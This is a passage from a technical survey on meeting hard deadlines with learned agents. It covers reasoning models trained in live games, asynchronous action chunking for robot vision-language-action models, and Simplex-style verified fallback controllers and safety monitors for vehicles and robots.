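3. While the search runs, a reflex policy picks a move for each frame in about 2 milliseconds.
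4. In the last frame, the agent makes the move that the search has chosen.

Every choice of planning time uses the same amount of computing per frame, so any gain comes from using that computing at better moments. Compared with the best fixed planning time, the learned choice raised the average score from 2,149 to 2,370 in Pac-Man, from 27.6 to 45.6 in Tetris and from 14.9 to 16.5 in Snake. Choosing the planning time at random did worse than keeping it fixed.

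The network learned to plan in different situations in each game. In Pac-Man, it reacted at once when a ghost was close and planned for four frames when the ghosts were far away. In Tetris, it reacted at once on a nearly empty board and planned on a crowded one. A rule that always gave the agent more planning time in danger would therefore have been wrong for Pac-Man. A vehicle is like Pac-Man in that it has less time to decide as an obstacle gets closer.

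Muppidi and colleagues then ran the game and the planner on separate GPUs at 8 to 12 frames per second. The agents scored about as well as in the original simulation at 9 frames per second. The fastest type of GPU stayed well within the frame time, but the slowest missed deadlines at the highest frame rates. These deadlines are easier to manage than a language model's because the number of simulations is fixed in advance, and only the time per simulation varies.

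The method needs an accurate simulator to predict the result of the planned move. These predictions are exact in the three video games, but a vehicle would have to predict what pedestrians and other drivers will do while it plans.

### Training a language model against the clock

Language models usually learn to reason in settings that wait for them, so their training doesn't penalize late answers. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with about 4 billion parameters, on versions of Snake and Frogger that keep moving while the model reasons. In Frogger, a frog has to cross a road without being hit. The games advance every 50 to 400 tokens, or every 1 to 8 seconds at the vehicle's 20 milliseconds per token. This is far closer to the vehicle's deadlines than Real-Time Reasoning Gym is.

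Their training method makes three changes:

1. The model practises in games that continue while it reasons.
2. Each time the game moves, the software inserts the new state into the model's unfinished reasoning, so that the model can reconsider before it acts.
3. Training starts with 1,600 tokens per game step and gradually speeds up. To reach 50 tokens, the software cuts the allowance by about a fifth after every 40 of the 640 training steps.

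The researchers added the changes one at a time and measured the average reward in Snake, where 1 is the maximum. The new task was a variant of the game that the model had not practised:

| Training | Practised tasks: 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens | New task: 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
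| + game keeps moving | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| + new states during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + gradual speeding up | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Practising in a moving game made the largest difference. Showing the model new states helped mostly at 200 tokens per step. Gradually increasing the speed helped most on the practised tasks at 100 and 50 tokens, but added almost nothing on the new task at 50 tokens.

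The token clock also omits the time the model takes to read each new state, because it counts only the tokens the model writes. On the vehicle, if reading a new scene took the full 0.12 seconds of a prefill, each update would take as long as writing six tokens.

A breakdown of the failures shows how a cap can replace one kind of error with another. In a new Frogger task with 50 tokens per step, the games ended as follows:

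| Method | Hit while still reasoning | Hit after a wrong move | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in a game that waits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained to answer when the tokens run out | 0% | 76% | 24% |
| Trained with all three changes | 19% | 12% | 69% |

The model that had to answer when its tokens ran out was never late, but it usually moved into danger. With 400 tokens per step, it won 97% of its games and the model with all three changes won 95%, so a simple cap works well when there is enough time. At 50 tokens, the model with all three changes won far more often, but in almost a fifth of the games a car hit the frog while the model was still reasoning, which on a vehicle would have been a missed hard deadline.

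Schneider and colleagues also tested AgileThinker, using the small model trained in a game that waited for its moves to play both roles. On new tasks, it earned an average of 18% of the maximum reward, no more than the same model without AgileThinker. The model with all three changes earned 83%. AgileThinker's score fell more slowly as the game sped up, but it started lower.

This doesn't contradict the results from Real-Time Reasoning Gym, because the two tests differed in almost every way. The DeepSeek models are far larger than Qwen3-4B, and they had at least 4,000 tokens per step, while Qwen3-4B had at most 400. The comparison shows that running two models in parallel isn't enough. The fast model must be able to turn half-finished reasoning into a good move, and a small model that hasn't been trained to do this may be unable to.

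The training method speeds up the world gradually, which is easy in a game but impossible on a road, so a vehicle's model would have to learn in a simulator. The study covers only one small model in simple games with a few possible moves.

### Paused games and live games

RealtimeBench (not to be confused with Realtime-Bench), the test set behind the fatal left turn in Snake, measures how much of its skill a model keeps when the game doesn't pause for its responses. Pan and colleagues published it in October 2026, with 180 tasks across six types of game. They score progress towards a fixed target from 0 to 100, and run the same tasks with the game paused during each response and with the game live. In a live game, the previous command stays in force until the model responds.

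They compared two very different models. GPT-6.1-sol is a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response. Jev is a "decision model", which scores a list of permitted actions instead of writing out an answer, and took about half a second. The scores were:

| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | Jev, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.2 | 29.3 | 6.2 | 21.8 |
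| Snake | 42.7 | 39.7 | 0.1 | 15.0 |
| Tetris | 57.1 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| Temple (running and dodging) | 43.9 | 25.7 | 0.6 | 10.9 |
| River (steering and shooting) | 38.0 | 41.6 | 0.1 | 8.6 |
| Bird (flying through gaps) | 33.2 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| Average | 43.9 | 28.3 | 1.51 | 13.51 |

GPT-6.1-sol wins five of the six games when they pause and loses all six when they don't. A designer who used paused tests to choose between the two models would pick the wrong one for live play.

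Speed alone isn't enough either. Of the 13 models tested without adaptation, StartLux 27B had the best live average, 16.62, and took 0.82 seconds per response. Several faster models scored less than half as much. A model that is quick on average can also be very slow at times. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed usually answered in less than a second in Mario, but one response in twenty took more than 13 seconds.

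Small changes of pace can have large effects. In Snake, Jev usually answered in 0.33 seconds, and 95% of its answers took no more than 0.44. When the game ran 50% faster, each step shrank from 0.67 seconds to 0.44, and Jev's score fell from 15.0 to 2.5. The shorter step no longer had room for the occasional slow answer or for delays in applying the move.

### Doing the slow thinking in advance

Pan and colleagues found a way to use GPT-6.1-sol's skill without waiting for it. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol acts as a teacher for Jev:

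1. Jev plays a set of practice games live, and the software records its failures.
2. The teacher goes back to saved moments in those games and tries other moves while the game is paused or slowed.
3. The teacher writes short instructions, Jev tries them at live speed, and the teacher revises them.
4. Jev keeps the new instructions only if they raise its score on a separate set of games.

The instructions to Jev include releasing Mario's jump button before jumping again and, in Snake, keeping an escape route instead of chasing food into a dead end. Jev plays alone during a scored game.

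After two rounds, Jev's average live score on held-out games rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six types of game. The teacher's practice and the student's practice both seem to matter. After one round, the full method gave 19.35, compared with 14.14 when only the teacher practiced and 13.07 when only the student did. Instructions that the teacher wrote from the recorded failures alone gave 13.08, which is no improvement.

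The same instructions helped three other models, though unevenly. StartLux 4B's score rose from 12.22 to 25.05, but about four-fifths of that gain came from Temple. StartLux 27B improved on average but got worse at Tetris and Temple. A designer who changes the fast model therefore has to test the instructions again.

For a machine with hard deadlines, this arrangement has two practical advantages over running two models at once. The slow model's response time no longer matters, and engineers can read and test the instructions before the machine uses them. Longer instructions take longer to process, so the designer must recalculate the prefill time. The teacher also needs situations it can replay, which for a vehicle means a simulator. RealtimeBench gives its models written descriptions of each game, so its scores don't reflect the delays and errors of perception.

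### What a better score is worth

All of these results are average scores in games or simulations. They show that an agent can use its time better, but they don't guarantee a limit on how long its next answer will take or how bad that answer could be. In most of the games, a late move loses some points or ends a round, which has little effect on the average.

Suppose similar training shortens the vehicle's typical answer from 60 tokens to 30. The cap is still 70 tokens and the WCET is still 1.5 seconds, because a rare answer can still use every token. But the model finishes more often. If it makes a decision every 1.5 seconds and the share of unfinished answers falls from 10% to 2%, the fallback takes over 48 times an hour instead of 240. The ride is much smoother, but the vehicle is safe only if the fallback works every time.

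## Keeping a robot moving while the next actions are computed

A robot arm needs commands faster than a large model can compute them. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), the arm's joints need a new target at least every 20 milliseconds, but a model that works from camera images takes 50 to 300 milliseconds to run. Most such robots therefore get their commands in batches, called action chunks.

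These chunks come from vision-language-action (VLA) models. Their input is camera images, an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and the current positions of the robot's joints. In a typical VLA model, a vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, then a smaller network refines random numbers into a chunk, usually in 5 or 10 steps.

These models take a fixed number of steps, so they are much easier to time than a language model that reasons before it answers. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) reports running a small VLA model 100 times on one observation. The runs averaged 405 milliseconds, and 95% took less than 408. These measurements don't establish a worst-case execution time (WCET).

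### Waiting or computing ahead

Suppose each chunk contains 50 actions and the robot applies 50 actions a second, so a chunk covers the second after the observation it was computed from. The robot uses about half of each chunk before switching to a newer one. Computing a chunk takes 80 milliseconds, the time *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports for a 4.7-billion-parameter model on a consumer graphics card.

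In synchronous execution, the robot applies 25 actions, stops, and waits 80 milliseconds for the next chunk. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how waiting affects success in simulated tasks with objects moving at 0.1 m/s. With a computing time of 100 milliseconds, a robot's success rate fell from 71.5% to 40.5% at placing a bowl on a moving plate, but only from 86.5% to 74.0% at picking up a moving bowl.

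The delay causes two separate problems. In the plate task, it makes accurate placement harder, because the bowl must land within a 3-centimetre zone and the plate moves 2 centimetres in 200 milliseconds. Pauses do more harm in other tasks. When the robot had to drop a package into a moving basket, 200-millisecond pauses cut the arm's average approach speed by 34%, and the arm fell behind the basket.

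In asynchronous execution, the model computes the next chunk of actions while the robot is still carrying out the current one, so the robot doesn't pause between chunks. In the basket task with a 200-millisecond delay, this raised the success rate from 48.5% to 81.5% for one model and from 57% to 92% for another, but a third model gained only 2 percentage points.

But asynchronous execution doesn't make the actions fresher. In the example, the actions are between 0.08 and 0.58 seconds old whether or not the robot waits. With a 200-millisecond delay, asynchronous execution didn't consistently restore success in the two tasks that depended most on up-to-date images.

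Computing the next chunk of actions while the robot moves also creates a new problem. By the time the chunk arrives, its first four actions are out of date, so the robot skips them and starts with the fifth. But the model chose the fifth action assuming the robot would carry out the first four, when it was actually following the old chunk. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of an arm that has to get past an obstacle. The old chunk goes over it and the new one goes under it, so switching between them makes the arm jerk violently, and averaging them can steer the arm towards the obstacle.

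### The buffer condition

The robot can keep moving only if each new chunk is ready before the stored actions run out. If a chunk has H actions, each lasting Δt, and a new computation starts every s actions:

computation + transmission + checking ≤ (H − s) × Δt

Here H is 50, s is 25 and Δt is 20 milliseconds, so the limit is 0.5 seconds. If chunk A comes from an observation at time 0 and chunk B from one at 0.5 seconds:

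| Delay for chunk B | B takes over at | Oldest action from A | Time without commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 s | 0.58 s | 0.58 s | None |
| 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | None |
| 0.6 s | 1.1 s | 1.0 s | 0.1 s |

*SR-VLA* (2026) expresses the gap as the total processing time minus the part that the robot's motion covers, or zero if the motion covers all of it. In the last row, the gap is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 seconds, or five missing commands, which the fallback controller has to supply. An arm whose commands are positions can usually hold still for that long, but a walking robot whose commands are forces may fall over.

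A slow computation also delays the next one. If the computation of chunk C starts only when B arrives at 1.1 seconds and also takes 0.6 seconds, C arrives at 1.7. B runs out at 1.5, so the second gap lasts 0.2 seconds. Starting a computation every 10 actions instead of every 25 would let the robot keep moving through a single computation of 0.8 seconds. But if every computation were slow, each could still take at most 0.5 seconds without causing a gap, because one chunk has to last through two computations.

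A longer chunk would tolerate longer delays, but as *Physical AI* notes, it can also prolong outdated behaviour. In Li, Han and colleagues' *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026), chunks of about one second worked best on two simulated test sets with moving objects. With longer chunks, the robot kept following plans made before the objects moved.

### Making the new chunk match the old one

Real-time chunking, the method that Black, Galliker and Levine introduced, prevents sudden changes of plan by making the model take the old chunk into account. With the settings in the example, it works as follows:

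1. When a computation starts, the software estimates the delay as the longest of the recent delays. Suppose this is 4 actions.
2. It fixes the first 4 actions of the new chunk to match the old chunk, since the robot will carry those out anyway.
3. The model fills in the rest. The software pulls the next 21 actions towards the old chunk, strongly at first and then more weakly, and leaves the last 25 free.
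4. The robot switches to the new chunk as soon as it is ready.

Researchers tested real-time chunking on a two-armed robot in 480 trials of tasks such as striking a match and folding a shirt. They then added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay. The robot's rate of progress stayed the same with real-time chunking but fell steadily when the robot waited for each chunk of actions to be computed. Two methods that averaged overlapping chunks shook the robot so much that they triggered its protective stop.

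The matching increased the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) avoids this increase by simulating the delay during training. The model receives the correct first few actions of a chunk and learns to produce the rest. On a real robot that built boxes and made espresso, this version performed about as well as the original, with a total delay of 108 milliseconds instead of 135.

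The designer has to choose the range of simulated delays in advance. Black, Ren and colleagues used 0 to 10 actions, or up to 200 milliseconds. In the example, a delay of 300 milliseconds would satisfy the buffer condition but be longer than any the model was trained on. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* describes another risk: the model may learn to continue the old actions and rely too little on the camera images. Its designers prevent the later actions in each chunk from drawing on the old ones, so they must depend on the images and the instruction.

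### Accounting for what has changed

Matching the old chunk makes the motion smoother, but the model still works from the robot's old position. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VLASH*, give it the position the robot will have when the new chunk takes over:

future position = current position + sum of the movements still to come

If the gripper is at 10 centimetres and its next four commands each move it 1 centimetre, the model receives 14 centimetres as the gripper's position. Tang and colleagues found that existing models make little use of this input, so they retrain the models by pairing the same image with different future positions and actions. In operation, the software calculates the position slightly further ahead than the measured delay.

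The camera image is still old, so *FutureRTC* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) also predicts how the model's internal representation of the image will change, mainly from the robot's own planned movements. This prediction can account for the arm moving across the picture, but it can't reveal a person who reaches into the workspace after the camera takes the image.

*Leave No Observation Behind* (Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) introduces A2C2, which uses new images instead of predicting them. The large model produces chunks of actions as usual. Before the robot applies each action, a small network corrects it using the latest observation, the planned action and its place in the chunk. In Agouzoul's measurements this network took about 7 milliseconds, which fits within a 20-millisecond step. It only corrects planned actions, so it can't help once the stored ones have run out.

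### How the corrections compare

Agouzoul's study, from May 2026, compares the four methods using the same software and base models. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with a robot arm, each chunk had 50 actions. The approximate success rates were:

| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 actions |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Training with simulated delays of up to 8 actions | 60% | 25% |
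| VLASH, trained for delays of up to 16 actions | 57–61% | 56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

At 50 actions a second, a delay of 20 actions lasts 0.4 seconds. The robot in the example would still have stored actions after that delay, but a model without correction loses about five-sixths of its success rate. Meeting the buffer condition is therefore not enough to make the actions useful.

A2C2 scored highest at delays of 4 actions or more, staying in the mid to high 60s up to a delay of 15. VLASH's result is probably too favourable, because the test gave it the robot's true future position, which a real robot would have to predict. The ranking also depends on the task. Training with simulated delay did much better on Kinetix, a set of simulated physics tasks such as throwing and balancing. A2C2 still solved over 90% of those tasks at a delay of 8 actions, compared with less than 40% for the uncorrected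 model.

Correcting for computing delay can also add to that delay. On the graphics card that Agouzoul used for timing, real-time chunking raised the average computing time from 405 to 470 milliseconds, and one run in twenty took 489 milliseconds or more. With the 0.5-second limit in the example, those slowest runs leave at most 11 milliseconds for transmission and checking.

### How quickly the robot can react

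Smooth motion doesn't mean the robot responds quickly. If something happens just after the camera takes an image, the robot can't respond until the model has processed the next one. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, calculate the range of reaction times from the delay L and the time E that the robot spends on each chunk:

waiting for each chunk: from L to 2L + E

computing during motion: from L to L + E

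With L = 0.08 and E = 0.5 seconds, the average reaction time is 0.37 seconds if the robot waits and 0.33 if it doesn't, so asynchronous execution saves only 0.04 seconds. The worst case is 0.58 seconds, in which a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 0.8 metres. The hazard calculation has to use 0.58 seconds, not the 0.08 seconds the model takes to run. If the designer also relies on the buffer to absorb delays of up to 0.5 seconds, the worst-case reaction time rises to 1 second.

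Starting a new computation every 4 actions would reduce the worst case to 0.16 seconds, but the model would have to run continuously. FASTER shortens the delay itself by finishing the first actions in one refinement step and sending them while the model computes the rest.

Li and colleagues found that faster updates don't always help. They tested a robot that picked cubes from a conveyor belt, with about 15 trials per setting. One version of the robot's model barely moved it during the first few actions of each chunk, so when the robot replanned too often, it kept repeating that slow start and never sped up. Real-time chunking also did as well as FASTER, despite having a longer delay, because it produced a smoother path that the robot could follow.

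A small correction network can react much sooner. For a network that takes 2 milliseconds and updates every action, *Catch Me If You Can* (2026) estimates an average reaction time of 2 milliseconds plus half a step, or 12 milliseconds at 50 actions a second. Reaction time here means the time until new information can affect an action, and the correction may still be wrong.

### Safety constraints on a chunk

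None of these methods checks whether an action is dangerous. Researchers have begun to add constraints based on control barrier functions, which change a command as little as possible to keep a system within a safe set of states. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution*, instead use a similar calculation to keep the new chunk close to the old one. On Kinetix, with a delay of 4 actions, it raised success to 68.3%, compared with 61.4% for real-time chunking and 49.0% with no correction. But staying close to the old chunk does not prevent a collision if that chunk is heading for one, and Yu and colleagues say their method gives no formal guarantee of staying within a safe set.

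*LIBERO-Safety* (2026) instead constrains the physical distance to obstacles. It adjusts a whole chunk of actions at once, and in a test on a real robot it steered the arm around a bottle. With asynchronous execution, however, the robot may carry out the last action in the chunk half a second after the check. If people can walk into the workspace, the required distance must include the 0.8 metres they could cover in that time.

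The alternative is to check each action again just before applying it, but that check has to be fast. A filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) takes about 43 milliseconds per action, which is fast enough for a robot with 50-millisecond steps but not for one with 20-millisecond steps. A second version, which looks for the safe action closest to the planned one, takes more than 200 milliseconds and could be used in the experiments only because the simulator paused while it ran.

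### When the delay is longer than planned

Computing during motion makes robots smoother and more successful, and the corrections preserve much of that gain as delays grow. Most of the evidence comes from tests with a constant delay. Agouzoul's LIBERO tests simulate a delay by giving the model an old observation, so the robot can never run out of actions. Lu and colleagues treat the delay as constant in their formulas. Real-time chunking adapts to changing delays by using the longest recent delay as its estimate, but the next delay could be longer, and the published algorithm doesn't specify what the robot should do if its stored actions run out.

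Success rates are also low when tasks have strict time limits. *Roboclock* (2026) tests robot models on 60 tasks with requirements such as response deadlines. VLA models trained for these tasks succeeded in at most 8.3% of cases when their computing time counted.

The buffer condition still gives a useful guarantee because it depends only on timing. If the total delay has a proven upper bound below 0.5 seconds, the robot in the example will always have a next action. Without such a bound, the software has to check at every handover how much stored motion is left and call the fallback before that motion runs out. None of the corrections proves that the remaining actions are safe to carry out.

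If a chunk arrives after the fallback has taken over, it is safer to discard it and start again from a new observation, although this keeps the fallback in control for at least another 80 milliseconds. In the 0.6-second case, the model computed chunk B assuming that the robot would keep following chunk A, but the fallback has been in control for the last 0.1 seconds. The position that VLASH predicted may now be wrong, and the robot may not have carried out the actions that real-time chunking fixed in advance.

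## Building a fallback controller that is always ready

When a plan is late or a robot's stored actions run out, the fallback controller has to supply a command at once. The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which engineers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s for factories that wanted to install new control software without stopping production. A single bug could bring down a whole line. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes how to try out new software while a simpler program stands ready to take over. In its demonstration, a computer balanced an upright pole while audience members inserted bugs into the control program, but the bugs could not make the balancing worse.

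Here the AI agent replaces the new software as the high-performance controller, which nobody has to verify. The verified fallback stays ready, and the monitor decides whether the agent or the fallback controls the machine. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as separating an agent's capability from its authority.

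### Treating a late answer as a wrong one

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting problem. Suppose that a fast sorting program is too complex to verify, but engineers have proved that a slow one, bubble sort, is correct. The system can still use the fast program safely:

1. The fast program receives the list through a verified interface that lets it rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any.
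2. A timer starts, set to the speed that the fast program is supposed to achieve.
3. If the program finishes in time, a verified check goes through the list once to see whether it is in order.
4. If the list is in order, the system uses it. If the list is out of order or the timer has run out, bubble sort does the work.

The system uses bubble sort whenever the fast program's answer is late or wrong, so the designer needs only one remedy for both failures. The whole system also has a bounded running time, even though the fast program may not.

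Driving is harder to check than sorting, because no quick test shows whether a steering command is the right one. The monitor can instead test whether the fallback could still keep the vehicle safe after the command. If so, it gives the command the benefit of the doubt. The safety argument then has three steps:

1. The vehicle starts in the safe set, the states from which the fallback can keep it safe indefinitely.
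2. The agent's command takes effect only if the vehicle will still be in the safe set at the next check.
3. If there is no such command, because the agent is late or wrong, the fallback takes over and keeps the vehicle in the safe set.

The vehicle therefore never leaves the safe set, however the agent behaves. This holds even for a language model with no worst-case execution time (WCET), though a slow model makes the fallback take over more often.

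### What the fallback needs

The guarantee now depends on the fallback and the monitor, which must meet four requirements:

- The fallback has a safe set that it never leaves once it is in control.
- The fallback and the monitor each have a WCET, and they pass a schedulability test together with everything else on their processor.
- They receive current sensor data that doesn't pass through the agent.
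- No single failure of a processor, network or power supply can disable the agent and the fallback together.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system to balance a pole on a rotating arm. They used a hypervisor, which divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. The neural network ran in one virtual machine, on three processor cores under ordinary Linux. The monitor and the fallback ran in another, on the fourth core under a real-time operating system. Only the second virtual machine could read the sensors or drive the motor.

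Every 4 milliseconds, a control task on the protected side read the sensors, sent the readings to the network and calculated the fallback's command. It then passed either that command or the one from the network to the motor. The fallback's command was always ready, so switching to it involved no start-up delay. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor checked whether the pole was in the safe set and whether a fresh command had arrived from the network.

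In 10,000 measurements, the longest round trip through the network took 3.976 milliseconds, only 0.024 milliseconds under the 4-millisecond limit. That margin would be a weak basis for guaranteeing a hard deadline, but here a late command only triggers the fallback controller. Each measured step on the protected side took less than 4 microseconds.

### The safe set of a braking vehicle

The vehicle in the worked example has a fallback that brakes at a steady rate a until it stops. With d for the distance to a stationary obstacle, v for the speed and τ for the fixed delays, the vehicle is in the safe set if:

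d ≥ vτ + v²/2a

With a = 5 m/s² and τ = 0.5 seconds, the smallest safe distances are:

| Speed | Travelled during delays | Braking distance | Smallest safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 5 m |
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m |
| 12 m/s | 6 m | 14.4 m | 20.4 m |
| 15 m/s | 7.5 m | 22.5 m | 30 m |

This is another form of the deadline calculation. At 10 m/s and 30 metres from the obstacle, the vehicle has 15 metres to spare, which it covers in 1.5 seconds.

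The designer must also show that the fallback keeps the vehicle in the set. In a short time Δt, the braking vehicle gets vΔt closer to the obstacle, and its remaining braking distance also shrinks by vΔt, so the spare distance stays the same until the vehicle stops.

The set is only as reliable as the figures used to compute it, so the monitor has to use the worst values the design allows. If the agent could be accelerating at 2 m/s² during the half-second delay, the smallest safe distance at 10 m/s rises from 15 metres to 17.4. If instead a wet road limits braking to 3 m/s², it rises to 21.7.

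### Safe sets for harder systems

A balancing pole or a walking robot can't simply brake, so no such short formula describes its safe set. Engineers mainly use three methods:

| Method | How it works | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function | Find an energy-like quantity that falls whenever the fallback is in control. The states below a chosen level form the safe set. | The function is hard to find for complex systems, and the set is usually smaller than it could be |
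| Reachability analysis | Calculate every state the system could reach within a given time, including the effects of disturbances. | The calculation is slow and grows rapidly with the number of variables |
| Control barrier function | Express safety as a quantity that must not cross a threshold, and allow only commands that respect it. | Engineers must find the function and show that an allowed command always exists |

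Nesti and colleagues used a Lyapunov method for the pole. If x lists the two angles and their rates of change, and P is a table of weights calculated in advance, the safe set is:

xᵀPx < 1

The monitor needed less than 0.4 microseconds to calculate this number. The researchers tested the set by varying the parameters of their model by 5% and looking for states in the set from which the fallback would fail. They found none, but note that such sampling can't give an absolute guarantee. They also did not predict where each command would lead, and relied on the set being smaller than the true one.

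Simulation is an easier way to estimate a safe set, but it can miss the worst case. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) used it for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. They ran 1,190,700 simulations of the fallback, which follows the path at no more than 0.5 m/s. The robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres when it started from the states they chose as the safe set. In later tests with a poorly trained agent, it strayed 0.936 metres because the track had sharper corners than the simulated paths. It stayed within the 1-metre limit only because the limit left room for the error.

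### The safety check needs its own deadline

A safe set calculated in advance has to allow for every situation the machine might meet, so it is often very cautious. The monitor can instead calculate the set while the machine runs, using the actual positions of the obstacles. But the machine keeps moving during the calculation, so a correct warning, like a correct plan, can come too late.

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, tested this on a one-tenth-scale racing car. The car's controller ran every 50 milliseconds, and the check had 25 milliseconds to run. It calculated where the agent's command could take the car over the next second, and the fallback took over if any of those positions touched an obstacle.

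The check is an anytime algorithm. It first covers the car's possible positions with large boxes, which always include more space than the car can reach. If time remains, it halves the time step and repeats the calculation with a tighter fit. Only a completed pass gives an answer, which is sound for the assumed model, so the software estimates whether it has time for another pass before starting one.

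The estimate was sometimes wrong. At 1 m/s, a check on the car's own computer took 9.4 milliseconds on average, but the slowest check in each one-minute run averaged 31.6 milliseconds. About 0.03% of checks exceeded their budget, or roughly one every three minutes. On a laptop running the simulator, 2.8% did. Musau and colleagues used ordinary Linux and report the longest observed times, not a worst-case execution time (WCET).

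For a hard deadline, the first coarse pass needs a worst-case execution time that fits in the time budget. More accurate passes can use whatever time is left. If the first pass doesn't finish in time, the monitor should treat the command as unsafe.

A good check doesn't make up for an unverified fallback. Musau and colleagues used a fallback that steered towards the widest gap at up to 0.3 m/s, and assumed it was safe. It prevented every collision by a controller that followed a fixed path, but a learned controller still crashed in some settings. In one setting, a third controller had no collisions in ten runs without the fallback but crashed in all ten runs with it. The other cars drove at 0.5 m/s, so they may have hit the car from behind while the slower fallback was driving it.

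### Parts that the agent and the fallback share

Engineers often protect a system by running the same program on several computers and taking a majority vote. This helps when one computer breaks, but not when the program contains a mistake, because every copy has the same mistake. According to *GURU* (2026), experience with digital control systems in nuclear plants shows that these shared software faults are the main concern, and the established defence is to use different designs.

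Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight control software is new and complex, while its secondary software uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft in conditions that the secondary software can also handle.

For the vehicle, the designer has to look for every part that both controllers need:

| Shared part | How it can disable both controllers | Remedy |
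|---|---|---|
| Processor | The model exhausts the memory or crashes the operating system | A separate processor, or a hypervisor that reserves cores and memory |
| Network | The agent's computer sends so many messages that the brake command can't get through | A separate connection to the brakes |
| Power supply | A short circuit in the agent's computer cuts the power | A separate supply with its own battery |
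| Sensor | Dirt covers the only lidar (a laser distance sensor) | A second sensor of another type, and braking when data stops |
| Software | Both controllers use a library with the same bug | Separately designed software for the fallback |

The hypervisor in the pole experiment protects the fallback from a crash or overload on the agent's side, but both sides run on the same chip. If the chip fails, neither can send a command. Brakes that engage automatically when commands or power are lost would handle this failure, as long as stopping is safe.

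Extra computers also take time to react. Sha and colleagues describe a group of three in which one, the leader, controls the machine and the other two can vote to replace the leader. They proved that a faulty leader stops controlling the machine within twice the group's longest sampling period after its fault becomes detectable. If that period is 20 milliseconds, the change can take up to 40 milliseconds, in which time a vehicle at 10 m/s travels 0.4 metres. The fixed delays must include this time.

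### Handing control back to the agent

In early versions of Simplex, an agent that lost control stayed switched off until a person turned it back on. Under that rule, a language model that is late several times an hour would soon be useless. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) hands control back automatically and retrains the agent while the fallback is in charge. Meanwhile, the agent keeps proposing commands, which the machine doesn't carry out. A simulator predicts what each command would have done, and training penalises the dangerous ones.

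They tested this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 fixed obstacles. Its fallback braked to a stop, turned in a clear direction and drove on. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and was in control for an average of about 16 seconds in those runs. The researchers then tested the network without the fallback from 1,000 starting points. It made a move that would have triggered the fallback in 100 runs before retraining and in 8 afterwards. It also reached the target in 970 runs, up from 865.

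The second test was on an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. The controller can't remove insulin after an overdose, so the fallback switches off the pump while the patient can still recover. The researchers deliberately used a poorly trained network. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs, but in none of the remaining 9,600.

Training must not hide the fallback's corrections from the agent. In a simulated pole-balancing test, some networks trained while the fallback silently replaced their dangerous commands. They still gave a dangerous command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for such commands gave none.

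Later systems use other fallbacks and other rules for returning control:

| System | Fallback | When the agent regains control |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Simplex rover | Brakes, turns and drives on | The nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away |
| Musau and colleagues' racing car | Steers slowly towards the widest gap | The agent's commands have been safe for 1.5 seconds |
| Nesti and colleagues' pole | Balances with a simple formula | xᵀPx has fallen below 0.1 |
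| Nesti and colleagues' rover | Limits the speed, then stops | A person approves it after a stop |
| Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot | Follows the path slowly | 12.45 seconds have passed and the next state is safe |

Nesti and colleagues' rover had a fallback controller that used only lidar. As the rover drove along a corridor and got closer to an obstacle, the fallback limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it. The fallback stopped the rover short of a wall even when the network's output was set to the maximum of about 3 m/s. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the fallback ordered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the speed limits were enough for the rover to finish the course without an emergency stop.

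The timing evidence is weaker for the rover than for the pole. The rover's fallback ran on a reduced version of Linux, and all 3,000 measured cycles finished on time, but nobody calculated a bound on how long a cycle could take. The researchers also chose the speed limits by experiment, because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor.

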